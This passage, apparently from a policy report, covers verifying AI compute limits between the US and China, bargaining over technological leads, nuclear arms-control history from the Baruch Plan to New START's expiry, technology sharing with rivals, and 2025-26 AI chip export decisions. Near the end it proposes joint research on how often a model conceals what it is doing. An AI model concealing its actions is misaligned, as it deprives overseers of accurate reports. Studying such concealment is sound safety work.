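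The remedy would probably help most with military data centres. A defence ministry could try to show, without revealing what its computers had been doing, that no large training run had taken place. Limits on the connections between chips might achieve some of this soon, because an inspector can check the cables without learning anything about the code. An inspector or a camera would still have to be in the building.

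Filtering does less to protect secrets in the declarations themselves. A laboratory would like to hide the date and size of its next big training run from its competitors, but the rule requires it to declare both. A filter could at most remove unnecessary detail or restrict who sees the declaration.

If a sealed system reported that a Chinese data centre had broken the rule, Beijing could blame a fault or American tampering. Washington would want to see the evidence, which might include the information the system was built to protect. Daley's secretariat could then request supervised access, but the two governments would have to agree beforehand on how much it could see.

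He also wants experts from both sides to agree on assumptions about how a state might cheat and use them to test monitoring systems before negotiators take fixed positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. AI would require much shorter cycles. Joint testing also cannot settle matters permanently, as the Geneva scientists of 1958 found.

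### When compute stops measuring danger

All these methods rely on a large training run being a good sign of a powerful model, which becomes less true as developers find more efficient ways to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²², which is below the level at which their draft requires approval. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

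A model can also become more capable without another large training run, for example by using more computing power on each answer, which a declaration rule would not reveal. Daley therefore defends compute only as a near-term indicator, which both sides would have to revise as the technology changes. Similarly, Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while others prepare defences. Limits on making chips could give them more time, but would have serious drawbacks.

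The draft agreement tries to keep its thresholds useful by restricting research into more efficient training. It needs many of its interviews and auditors to enforce this restriction, because a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. A ban needs some protection of this kind, since one dangerous model trained below the threshold could defeat its purpose. A declaration rule could miss more models and still be useful, because neither country would have given up its own development in return for the warnings.

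The two governments could also lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

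## Giving up a lead: how much and in what order

Even if inspectors could find every hidden cluster of chips, the leading state would still have to decide whether an agreement was worth the lead it would lose. Both states benefit from a lower risk of disaster, but only the leader gives up an advantage. A deal that makes both states safer can therefore fail over relative gains, or over which state has to act first.

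### The price of a lead

An example with invented numbers shows how a leader might decide. Two rivals are developing a dangerous technology, with a 10% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100. An agreement that put them on the same level would cut the chance to 4%. Each side's expected loss would fall from 10 to 4, a gain of 6. In return, the leader would give up a lead worth 20 if it lasts and nothing if the follower catches up anyway.

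| Chance that the lead would last | What the leader gives up | Leader's net gain | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 1 | Accept |
| 30% | 6 | 0 | Either |
| 40% | 8 | −2 | Refuse |

The rows differ only in how confident the leader is in its lead. The danger and the follower's honesty are the same in each. A greater danger would also affect whether the leader accepts. If the agreement cut the risk from 20% to 4%, each side would gain 16, and the leader would accept unless it was more than 80% sure of staying ahead.

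Equality is much better for the follower than for the leader. Suppose the follower loses 20 from being behind if the lead lasts. If the chance of that is 40%, the follower gains 14 from equality, with 6 coming from the lower risk and 8 from no longer expecting to stay behind. The leader loses 2. As a compromise, the leader could keep a tenth of its lead. That would be worth 2 to the leader, so it would break even, and the follower would still gain 12.

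Governments find such compromises hard because a follower that gains from one agreement may become strong enough to demand better terms in the next. How much this matters depends on who the rival is; the United States, for example, would give up very little to stay ahead of Canada.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how American officials disagreed about how long this lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, thought Soviet industry was too backward and Soviet uranium too poor for that. Many officials agreed with him and expected the monopoly to last many years. The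 Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed giving up the American atomic monopoly. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired it with David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who worked out the details of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still have their own nuclear power stations.

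The consultants also proposed that the authority spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own territory, none would be far ahead. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in stages, but it would not stop making bombs before the authority existed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan, and Baruch changed the Acheson-Lilienthal report substantially. On 14 June 1946, he told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He kept the proposed authority but left mining and refining to private companies. The report had relied on openness and cooperation, but Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including an atomic attack. No permanent member of the Security Council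 could veto the punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet atomic resources and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone had shown they could detect a secret Soviet bomb project.

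Baruch spent much of the negotiation attacking the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered, because a great power that broke the treaty would face the threat of war, not a vote. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, agreed, and thought the Soviet Union had a much better reason to object to the order of the stages. He compared the talks to a card game in which Moscow held two cards that Washington couldn't see, its uranium deposits and the state of its research. Baruch, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, similarly asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process.

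In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto because the plan could not work without the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American and Soviet governments had by then spent months negotiating for propaganda. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949.

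### Whether another order could have worked

The Americans could have offered to stop making bombs while the survey was under way. This would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint, and the Americans would have given up little, because they could have restarted production if the talks failed. But once the surveyors had learned where the Soviet plants were, the Soviet Union could not have made that information secret again. A fairer plan would have begun with concessions that each state could reverse.

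Smaller steps would not have solved the problem. Suppose the United States had 20 bombs and destroyed two each time the Soviet Union opened another tenth of its sites. After nine rounds, the United States would still have had two bombs and a monopoly. The Soviet Union would have been in danger much earlier, because an enemy that knows where half the plants are can probably cripple a bomb project. Dividing an exchange into steps makes it safer only if each step matters about equally, and here the first sites opened and the last bombs destroyed mattered most.

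Gromyko's order had the opposite defect, because the United States would have given up its main protection against the Soviet army at the start, in return for a promise. Many American officials wanted the bomb because the United States did not have enough troops to defend Western Europe.

Even a perfectly timed exchange would have left the United States ahead, since its engineers knew how to build a bomb and Soviet engineers did not. Spreading the authority's plants around the world would have reduced this advantage. But Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Soviet physicist advising the delegation, expected any such authority to be American in practice. Some scholars therefore think Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to make American dominance permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what the nuclear age can teach about AI, cites this interpretation.

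Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945, did not want foreign inspectors, and thought he could catch up. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. On the American side, Baruch and his advisers wanted a deal only if it required no substantial compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet leadership content with second place.

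They acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. The United States also never made an offer that would have seriously tested Stalin's intentions. Still, it is hard to think of an order of concessions that would have satisfied both sides. A better order can protect a state against betrayal halfway through, but the two sides also disagreed about where the process should end, because Stalin wanted a bomb and many American officials wanted to keep theirs.

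A more realistic view of the lead might have made the Americans keener to negotiate, but it might also have made some of them keener to attack, since a state that expects to lose a monopoly may use force to stop its rival from catching up. According to a member of his audience, even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had often sympathised with pacifists, argued in a speech that the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think American overconfidence may have helped to prevent such a war.

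### Unequal ceilings in SALT I

By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, and the two governments agreed on limits. On 26 May they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that covered offensive missiles. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls the Interim Agreement a "holding action", a five-year freeze to allow time for further talks. Each side kept the launchers it had or was building, and could add submarine launchers, up to a ceiling, only by scrapping older ones. The submarine baselines in the table come from the protocol published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The agreement gave no figure for land-based launchers, so the Soviet figure in the table is an American estimate.

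| Missile launchers under the Interim Agreement | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based, at the time of the freeze | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| On submarines, at the time of the freeze | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Submarine ceiling if the state scrapped older launchers | 710 | 950 |

The Soviet total was 38% higher, but the agreement did not cover long-range bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both. It had about three times as many long-range bombers as the Soviet Union and roughly twice as many long-range warheads, and it was already deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target.

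*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, defended the agreement in terms of relative gains, arguing that it would interrupt Soviet programmes without affecting the new American warheads or a planned American submarine system. The notes also argued that critics should compare the agreement with having none, in which case the Soviet Union would go on building missiles.

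Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state and a leading critic of the talks, thought the United States had accepted a permanent disadvantage in the Interim Agreement in return for a temporary advantage. The Soviet Union could learn to put several warheads on a missile, and it would then have more missiles to put them on, many of them larger. Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits on intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it by 56 to 35, and Congress approved the agreement with Jackson's wording on 30 September 1972.

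Jackson was right about the warheads. Soviet engineers tested missiles with multiple warheads in 1973 and began deploying them soon afterwards. American negotiators had kept their lead in multiple warheads out of the agreement because it was valuable, but the lead began to shrink within a few years. The briefing notes were also right that the Soviet Union was adding missiles much faster than the United States, so refusing to sign would probably have left the Americans further behind in the number of missiles.

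At a meeting in Vladivostok in November 1974, the two governments accepted the principle of equality and agreed that each could have 2,400 missiles and bombers. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* calls this agreement a major breakthrough. The Soviet Union dropped its demand to count American aircraft based in Europe. Yet Jackson also opposed the treaty that followed in 1979, partly because it let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles while the United States had none.

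The American and Soviet forces were so different that no single number could make them equal. The United States, for instance, had to protect allies across an ocean, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours. Negotiators can use such differences to give each side an advantage it values, but opponents in each country can also point to the measure on which their own side did worse.

### China and the end of New START

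The present dispute over nuclear arms control involves China as well as the United States and Russia. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 he offered to keep respecting them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same.

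Trump at first called this a good idea but never accepted it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than 50 years. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said real arms control in this century was impossible without China.

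Kristensen and Korda estimated in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026) gives figures for individual countries from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), with which Kristensen and Korda work.

| January 2026 | All warheads | Deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | 1,796 |
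| United States | 5,042 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |

Russia and the United States had about 86% of the world's warheads. Their deployed totals are above New START's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

On 16 October 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said it would be unfair, unreasonable and impossible for China to join disarmament talks at this stage, and repeated that its nuclear forces were on a completely different scale from those of the United States and Russia, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). China has instead proposed that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It already has such a policy, so it would give up little by making the promise. The United States would give up much more, because it has long reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first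 in defence of its allies.

The obvious compromises fail because the arsenals differ so much in size. If all three countries accepted the old limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could deploy 45 times as many as it has now, and Washington would regard the limit as permission for a huge Chinese build-up. If all three froze their arsenals instead, the United States would keep eight warheads for every Chinese one, which Beijing would regard as permanent inferiority.

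Rubio's demand still has a serious argument behind it, because equal limits are stable between two powers, but an American arsenal equal to Russia's is smaller than Russia's and China's combined. China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and has since loaded hundreds of missiles into new silo fields. SIPRI thinks it could eventually have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States, according to defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. But the Chinese build-up seems to have slowed. SIPRI had estimated about 100 new warheads a year since 2023, yet its latest figure is only about 20 higher than its January 2025 figure.

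The United States gave up a lot by letting the Russian limits go in order to put pressure on China. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, says in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* that the limits had restrained any Russian build-up and that American intelligence could tell whether Russia was keeping to them. Accepting Putin's offer for a year would have left time to approach Beijing. Opponents of the offer could reply that the United States would have restrained itself without inspections while China kept building, though one year would not have changed the balance much.

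Little has replaced the treaty. Washington and Moscow restored a military channel on the day it expired. The next day the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for talks soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). By December no negotiations on limits had begun, as Daryl Kimball complains in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor. China would dislike this for the same reason as before, although it would find a temporary freeze, with American and Russian cuts to follow, easier to accept than a permanent one.

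Faint signs suggest that Beijing might discuss terms. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that when the three countries' presidents agreed in November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, Xi's published statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. Trump said the same day that China had offered to stop building weapons if the United States cut 2,000. That would leave the United States with about 3,000, still almost five times as many as China. Only Trump has described this offer, and he said such a cut would be hard for him to make.

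China may be waiting to catch up before it accepts limits, as the Soviet Union did with a missile freeze. Countries that are behind do sometimes accept limits earlier. Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922, though its acceptance did not last. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000, but it has never ratified the treaty.

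### What the leader and the follower fear in AI

The nuclear powers eventually had less to gain from being ahead. A country that can destroy its attacker after being hit gets little extra safety from another thousand warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which further progress in AI would stop being valuable. AI also generates income across the whole economy, so a limit on it would reduce the leader's income as well as its military advantage. Private companies hold most of the American lead and would have to bear much of the cost of a bargain between governments.

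Some Americans also value the lead as a safety margin, because a developer that is well ahead can delay a dangerous model without letting a rival overtake it. On this view, an agreement that made the two countries equal would remove that margin. Whether the loss mattered would depend on how well the agreement itself controlled the danger.

Chinese officials have the opposite worry. If the two countries agreed not to add to the AI chips they have now, China would be accepting second place for as long as the agreement lasted, because the United States has many more. A rule written mainly by Americans could also keep China behind, though less openly, for example by making American testing methods the standard for every model.

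A ceiling on the size of training runs would instead favour China, because American companies could no longer use all their extra chips on one very large model, and Chinese companies could catch up with them at the ceiling. Each government could therefore choose a rule that looked neutral but favoured its own side. The United States would still have some advantages under a ceiling, since it could run more models at once and serve more users.

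In the worked example, whether both sides accept a deal depends on how likely each thinks the lead is to last without one. Let *a* be the leader's estimate of that chance and *b* the follower's. The deal leaves the leader with a fixed share *s* of its present lead. The leader accepts if 6 + 20*s* is at least 20*a*, and the follower accepts if 20*s* − 6 is no more than 20*b*. Both therefore accept if *s* is between *a* − 0.3 and *b* + 0.3.

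| Leader's estimate (*a*) | Follower's estimate (*b*) | Share of the lead that both would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0–55% |
| 50% | 50% | 20–80% |
| 75% | 25% | 45–55% |
| 90% | 10% | None |

The two sides have plenty of room to bargain if they agree about the odds, even when the lead is as likely to last as not. That room shrinks if each is confident of winning the race. Once their estimates of the odds differ by more than 60 percentage points, no terms suit both sides, even if both are honest and equally afraid of a disaster.

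Disagreement on that scale is plausible in AI, because nobody knows whether the American lead is growing. An American official could expect export controls to widen the gap, while a Chinese official could expect it to close because Chinese companies have matched earlier American models so quickly. Better shared measurements of what each country's models can do might narrow the disagreement, but each side would also learn how far ahead or behind it was, and the leading country would have less reason to compromise if it found that its lead was secure.

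The example also assumes that negotiators can divide a lead into shares. They could do this roughly with missiles by counting launchers. It would be much harder if AI systems began to improve themselves so quickly that a lead of a few months became permanent. Half of such a lead might be worth almost as much as all of it, or almost nothing, and each side would have reason to fight over the difference. A leader that expected its lead to become permanent would value staying ahead at far more than 20. But it would probably also expect greater danger, which raises the value of an agreement, so this expectation alone does not determine what the leader should do.

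The order of concessions may be easier to settle than it was in 1946, when one side had bombs and the other had secrets. Now both countries have advanced models and data centres, so they could give up the same kind of secret by exchanging lists of chips on the same day, one region at a time. The United States would probably reveal more because it has more chips, but neither side would have to reveal everything before the other started.

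Simultaneous concessions are harder to arrange with a limit on capability. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and both countries accept a ceiling at the current American level. The Americans would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could continue for six months before reaching it. The United States would have made its whole concession before anyone could see whether China would make its own. If China then exceeded the ceiling, inspectors might detect it quickly, but the Americans would already have lost their lead. A higher ceiling would give both governments time to test the inspections before either had to stop, but the technology would become more dangerous in the meantime.

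Lifting export controls, as China asked in Geneva, would also be a difficult first move for the United States. Advanced chips are a large part of its lead, and it could not take back chips it had sold.

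## Sharing technology with a rival in exchange for restraint

In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation asked for an end to American export controls, which meant asking for technology in return for cooperation. Governments have given technology to rivals for two reasons. One is to get a promise of restraint in exchange for something the rival wants, such as business for its rockets or faster chips. The other is to protect themselves. A country may show a rival how to lock its warheads or guard its plutonium because an accident or theft there would hurt everyone, so the giver benefits even if it gets nothing in return.

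A rival given technology as a reward for restraint may take it, grow stronger and carry on as before. If the technology is meant to make weapons safer, the rival's engineers may also learn how to make those weapons more effective, or how the giver's own weapons work. A government that trusts the new locks on its weapons might also keep more of them ready to fire.

Offering a benefit in exchange for restraint works only if the supplier is likely enough to withdraw it when the promise is broken. Suppose access to a market is worth 10 a year to a country, and the missile sales it has promised to give up are worth 4. If it sells the missiles anyway and the supplier closes the market, it gets 4 a year instead of 10, so it would do better to keep its promise. But the supplier's own companies make money in that market and will lobby to keep it open. If there is only a 30% chance that the supplier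 will close it, breaking the promise is worth an average of 4 + 0.7 × 10, or 11 a year. The chance has to be at least 40% for the threat to deter the sales. Technology that the country can keep for good gives the supplier even less leverage, because the supplier cannot withdraw it after delivery.

### Satellite launches and missile exports

For more than a decade, the United States tried sharing technology with China in exchange for restraint on missile exports. In 1987, the United States and six allies had set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The MTCR is a set of voluntary guidelines with no legal authority (Shirley Kan, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, 2005). China was not a member, but its cooperation was necessary because it had recently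 sold long-range missiles to Saudi Arabia.

The United States offered China space business as an inducement. In September 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let Chinese rockets launch American-built satellites. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress suspended these exports but allowed the president to make exceptions in the national interest. Kan (2003) counts 13 such waivers, covering 20 satellite projects, in *China*, a chronology of the satellite exports. The same Chinese aerospace organisations worked on both launches and missiles, so Washington could punish missile sales by stopping the exports.

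| Years | American sanctions | Chinese promise | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Began in May 1991 over missile technology for Pakistan, ended in March 1992 | To follow the MTCR guidelines | China was suspected of delivering complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November 1992 |
| 1993–94 | Began in August 1993 against 11 companies, ended in November 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles of the kind the MTCR restricts | Reports of missile aid to Pakistan and Iran continued |
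| 2000–01 | Washington waived sanctions for past transfers in November 2000 | Not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish an export control list | A Chinese company sent missile technology to Pakistan, and new sanctions began in September 2001 |

The promises were also narrower than they looked. According to a Senate committee report that Kan cites, the State Department had told Congress that China accepted the MTCR's guidelines but not its annex, the list of items they cover. Without the annex, China could argue about whether the guidelines covered a particular component.

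American threats were not very convincing either. President Clinton approved new satellite exports seven weeks before he imposed the sanctions of August 1993, and approved another in July 1994 while those sanctions were still in force. Satellite makers lobbied against the sanctions, and the chief executive of Hughes Electronics joined the lobbying. Each time the sanctions ended, China made another promise and got back business it had already had.

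The most generous offer came in 1998. According to a secret White House memo of 12 March, printed in The Washington Times, the administration proposed to support Chinese membership of the MTCR, lift all the Tiananmen restrictions on satellites and raise the launch quota in return for more cooperation on missile exports. Within weeks, a scandal had made such a bargain almost impossible.

### The Cox Report and the end of the launches

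In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral exploded. Insurers wanted outsiders to check the Chinese explanation, so Loral chaired a review by several satellite companies, including Hughes. In April 1998 The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Loral and Hughes had illegally shared their findings with China. Loral said that Chinese engineers had found the fault, a bad solder joint, by themselves and that the review had only agreed with them.

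A House committee under Republican Christopher Cox investigated, and published a declassified version of its report in May 1999. The Cox Report concluded that the companies had helped China improve its rockets, and accused China of stealing secret information about American nuclear warheads. China had launch failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996, but reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002.

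How much this helped Chinese missiles is disputed. China's satellite rockets were closely related to its long-range missiles. In a CIA comparison that Kan reproduces, six of 11 categories of technology were the same in both, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. But Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought any help had improved Chinese missiles only incrementally. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that satellite rockets were longer than the missiles, flexed more in flight and had bigger nose cones, so some of their problems differed. The companies eventually agreed to pay penalties: $13 million for Lockheed Martin, over a separate rocket motor, $20 million for Loral, and $32 million for Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite-making business.

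Even an incremental gain for China was a large concession, because China could keep it. The United States had thought of the arrangement as reversible, since it could stop the launches if China broke a promise, but it could not take back what Chinese engineers had learned about how to investigate an explosion.

Congress had begun to tighten the rules before the Cox Report came out. A 1998 law moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the stricter State Department. It also required the president to certify, before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, that the export would not measurably improve Chinese missiles or space rockets. China had no commercial launches between 2000 and Kan's October 2003 report. Congress relaxed the satellite rules for most countries in 2013 but kept the ban on launches from China.

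Chinese policy improved even without the inducement of satellite exports. In August 2002, when sanctions were again blocking those exports, China published the missile export controls it had promised in 2000, with a list modelled on the MTCR's. President Jiang Zemin was due to meet President George W. Bush two months later, so prestige and wider relations with Washington may by then have mattered more to China than launching satellites.

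In June 2004 China said it was willing to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). It had just joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, with the Bush administration's support, even though it had signed a contract in May for a second reactor in Pakistan. According to Arms Control Today, a State Department spokesman had said in February that Washington saw Chinese progress on proliferation. But the MTCR admits members only by consensus, and in October 2004 its members failed to agree on China. Some doubted that Beijing enforced its export controls, since Chinese companies were still reportedly supplying missile programmes abroad. Membership would also have protected those companies from some American sanctions and given China access to information that members share.

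Still, the bargain may have achieved something. China made more specific promises and wrote new export laws, and its exports shifted from complete missiles to parts and technical help, which are less useful to a buyer without its own engineers. Kan views this shift less favorably, because the help was harder to identify and made buyers better at building missiles themselves. Nobody can say how much of the change was due to satellites. China was willing to make promises in exchange for them, but many of its companies broke those promises, with or without the government's knowledge.

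### Why a simple lock is easier to share

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares American efforts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan after 2001. The Soviet Union got the idea for Permissive Action Links, the American locks on nuclear weapons, even though it was the main enemy of the United States. Ding argues that such sharing depends heavily on how complicated the technology is, rather than mainly on how hostile the two countries are.

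The first of these locks were fairly simple. They worked much like a combination lock in an electrical circuit, keeping a weapon from arming until someone entered a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described them in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would learn of them. Soviet engineers who understood the idea could design a version for their own weapons, without either country having to show the other its warheads.

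Later locks were much harder to share. Engineers built them deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them, and some would disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Anyone helping to fit such a lock would need to know a lot about the warhead, and would probably reveal a lot about American designs. The recipient would also need what Ding and others call tacit knowledge, skill that people cannot fully write down. An experienced engineer knows which tests to trust, how a part tends to fail and what to do when the manual is wrong. People usually acquire it by working together for a long time, which two governments that distrust each other are unlikely to allow.

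Russia in the 1990s was the exception, because personal trust between scientists came before the sensitive work. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992 and worked together on basic physics. They then used these relationships to better protect Russian plutonium and uranium, which required Americans to work at some of Russia's most secret sites.

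The United States and Pakistan trusted each other less. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, with equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. The United States did not share its advanced locks. American lawyers worried that this would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping other countries with their nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs. Fences and detectors raised both concerns less, because they are useful without anyone opening the warhead.

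Ding explains persuasively why enemies could share the idea of a lock. His argument is harder to test for the complex technologies, because he has few cases and several things changed at once. Russia in the 1990s was poor, friendly to Washington and worried about its own plutonium, so it might have cooperated even if the scientists had not known each other. It is also hard to know how much the Soviet Union learned from the American disclosures and how much its engineers would have worked out anyway.

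### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

China came closest to the Russian kind of cooperation through its nuclear laboratories. Siegfried Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that scientific contact had resumed in the 1970s, when China was "eager to learn" and the United States was far ahead. Hecker directed Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first US atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997.

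In the mid-1990s Los Alamos and the other two American weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia, began a formal exchange with their Chinese counterparts. The exchange covered subjects such as export controls, test-ban verification and guarding nuclear material, but not weapon design. In 1998 scientists from both countries demonstrated sensors, cameras and accounting methods for detecting missing nuclear material at a site in Beijing. Chinese scientists were interested in Permissive Action Links, but the United States never shared them.

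The exchange ended in the scandal over the Cox Report, which described contacts between scientists as one way China collected nuclear secrets. After that, American officials had little to gain from defending a programme that brought Chinese and American weapons scientists together. In May 1999 American aircraft also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington, and Beijing suspended talks on arms control and proliferation.

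American intelligence agencies confirmed that China had obtained secret information about American warheads, but this does not establish that China obtained it through the exchange. Much of the alleged espionage dated from before the exchange began, and stopping work on guarding plutonium did not recover what China already had. Opponents could reply that friendly meetings on any subject give intelligence officers a chance to identify people to approach. This risk is real, and it comes from the same personal relationships through which people share tacit knowledge.

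Official cooperation recovered slowly. In January 2004, the Energy Department and the China Atomic Energy Authority agreed to work together on nuclear security and export controls, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit (NTI 2026). Specialists without official authority still meet, and did so at the centre in July 2026. They can maintain relationships but cannot authorise anyone to share protected technology.

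Some AI safety knowledge is safer to share with a rival than the rest. A form for reporting incidents or a list of tests to run before releasing a model is simple to write down and reveals little about how to build one. But techniques that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product or weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of nuclear locks and suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and concentrate on risk management protocols and incident reporting. It also warns that later cooperation may depend on specialists getting to know each other now.

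These two pieces of advice conflict. If American and Chinese researchers exchange only documents, they will probably not develop the working relationships that made difficult transfers to Russia possible, and a laboratory that trains an unsafe model needs hands-on help more than documents. They could begin by working together on problems with little value to a developer, such as measuring how often a model conceals what it is doing, though a developer can still learn from a good test what to improve.

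### The chip decisions of 2025 and 2026

Selling AI chips to a rival can give it an incentive for restraint but provides almost no protection, since a faster chip does not make a model safer. The Trump administration changed its mind several times about which AI chips China could buy.

In April 2025 the US government required licences for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. The requirement in practice stopped sales until July, when the government let them resume. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, connected this decision to a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

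Trump next approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power by the measure used in American export rules. He announced the approval in December 2025, and the Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*, each chip had to pass through the United States for third-party inspection, and the US government would take 25% of the price. The rules also limited the number of chips and excluded military users. By May about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy, but Beijing blocked the purchases and no chips had shipped. In November Trump said that Nvidia had not sold many, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, INTC Stocks Ease Post 5-Day Rout* reports that Nvidia had paused the sales without giving a reason.

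In November 2025 Trump said he would let nobody outside the United States have the most advanced of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*. A year later, at a summit in Shenzhen, he told Fox News that he would allow Blackwell sales to China "in two years or three years", because Nvidia would have something better by then. His term ends in January 2029, so his successor may make the decision. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* adds that a bill to keep Blackwells out of China for at least 18 months had reached the final negotiations over the annual defence package.

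| Chip | What Washington asked for in return |
|---|---|
| H20, 2025 | Rare-earth magnets, 15% of the revenue |
| H200, 2025–26 | 25% of the price, inspection in the United States, limits on numbers and military use |
| Blackwell, possible later sales | Nothing from China; newer chips must exist |

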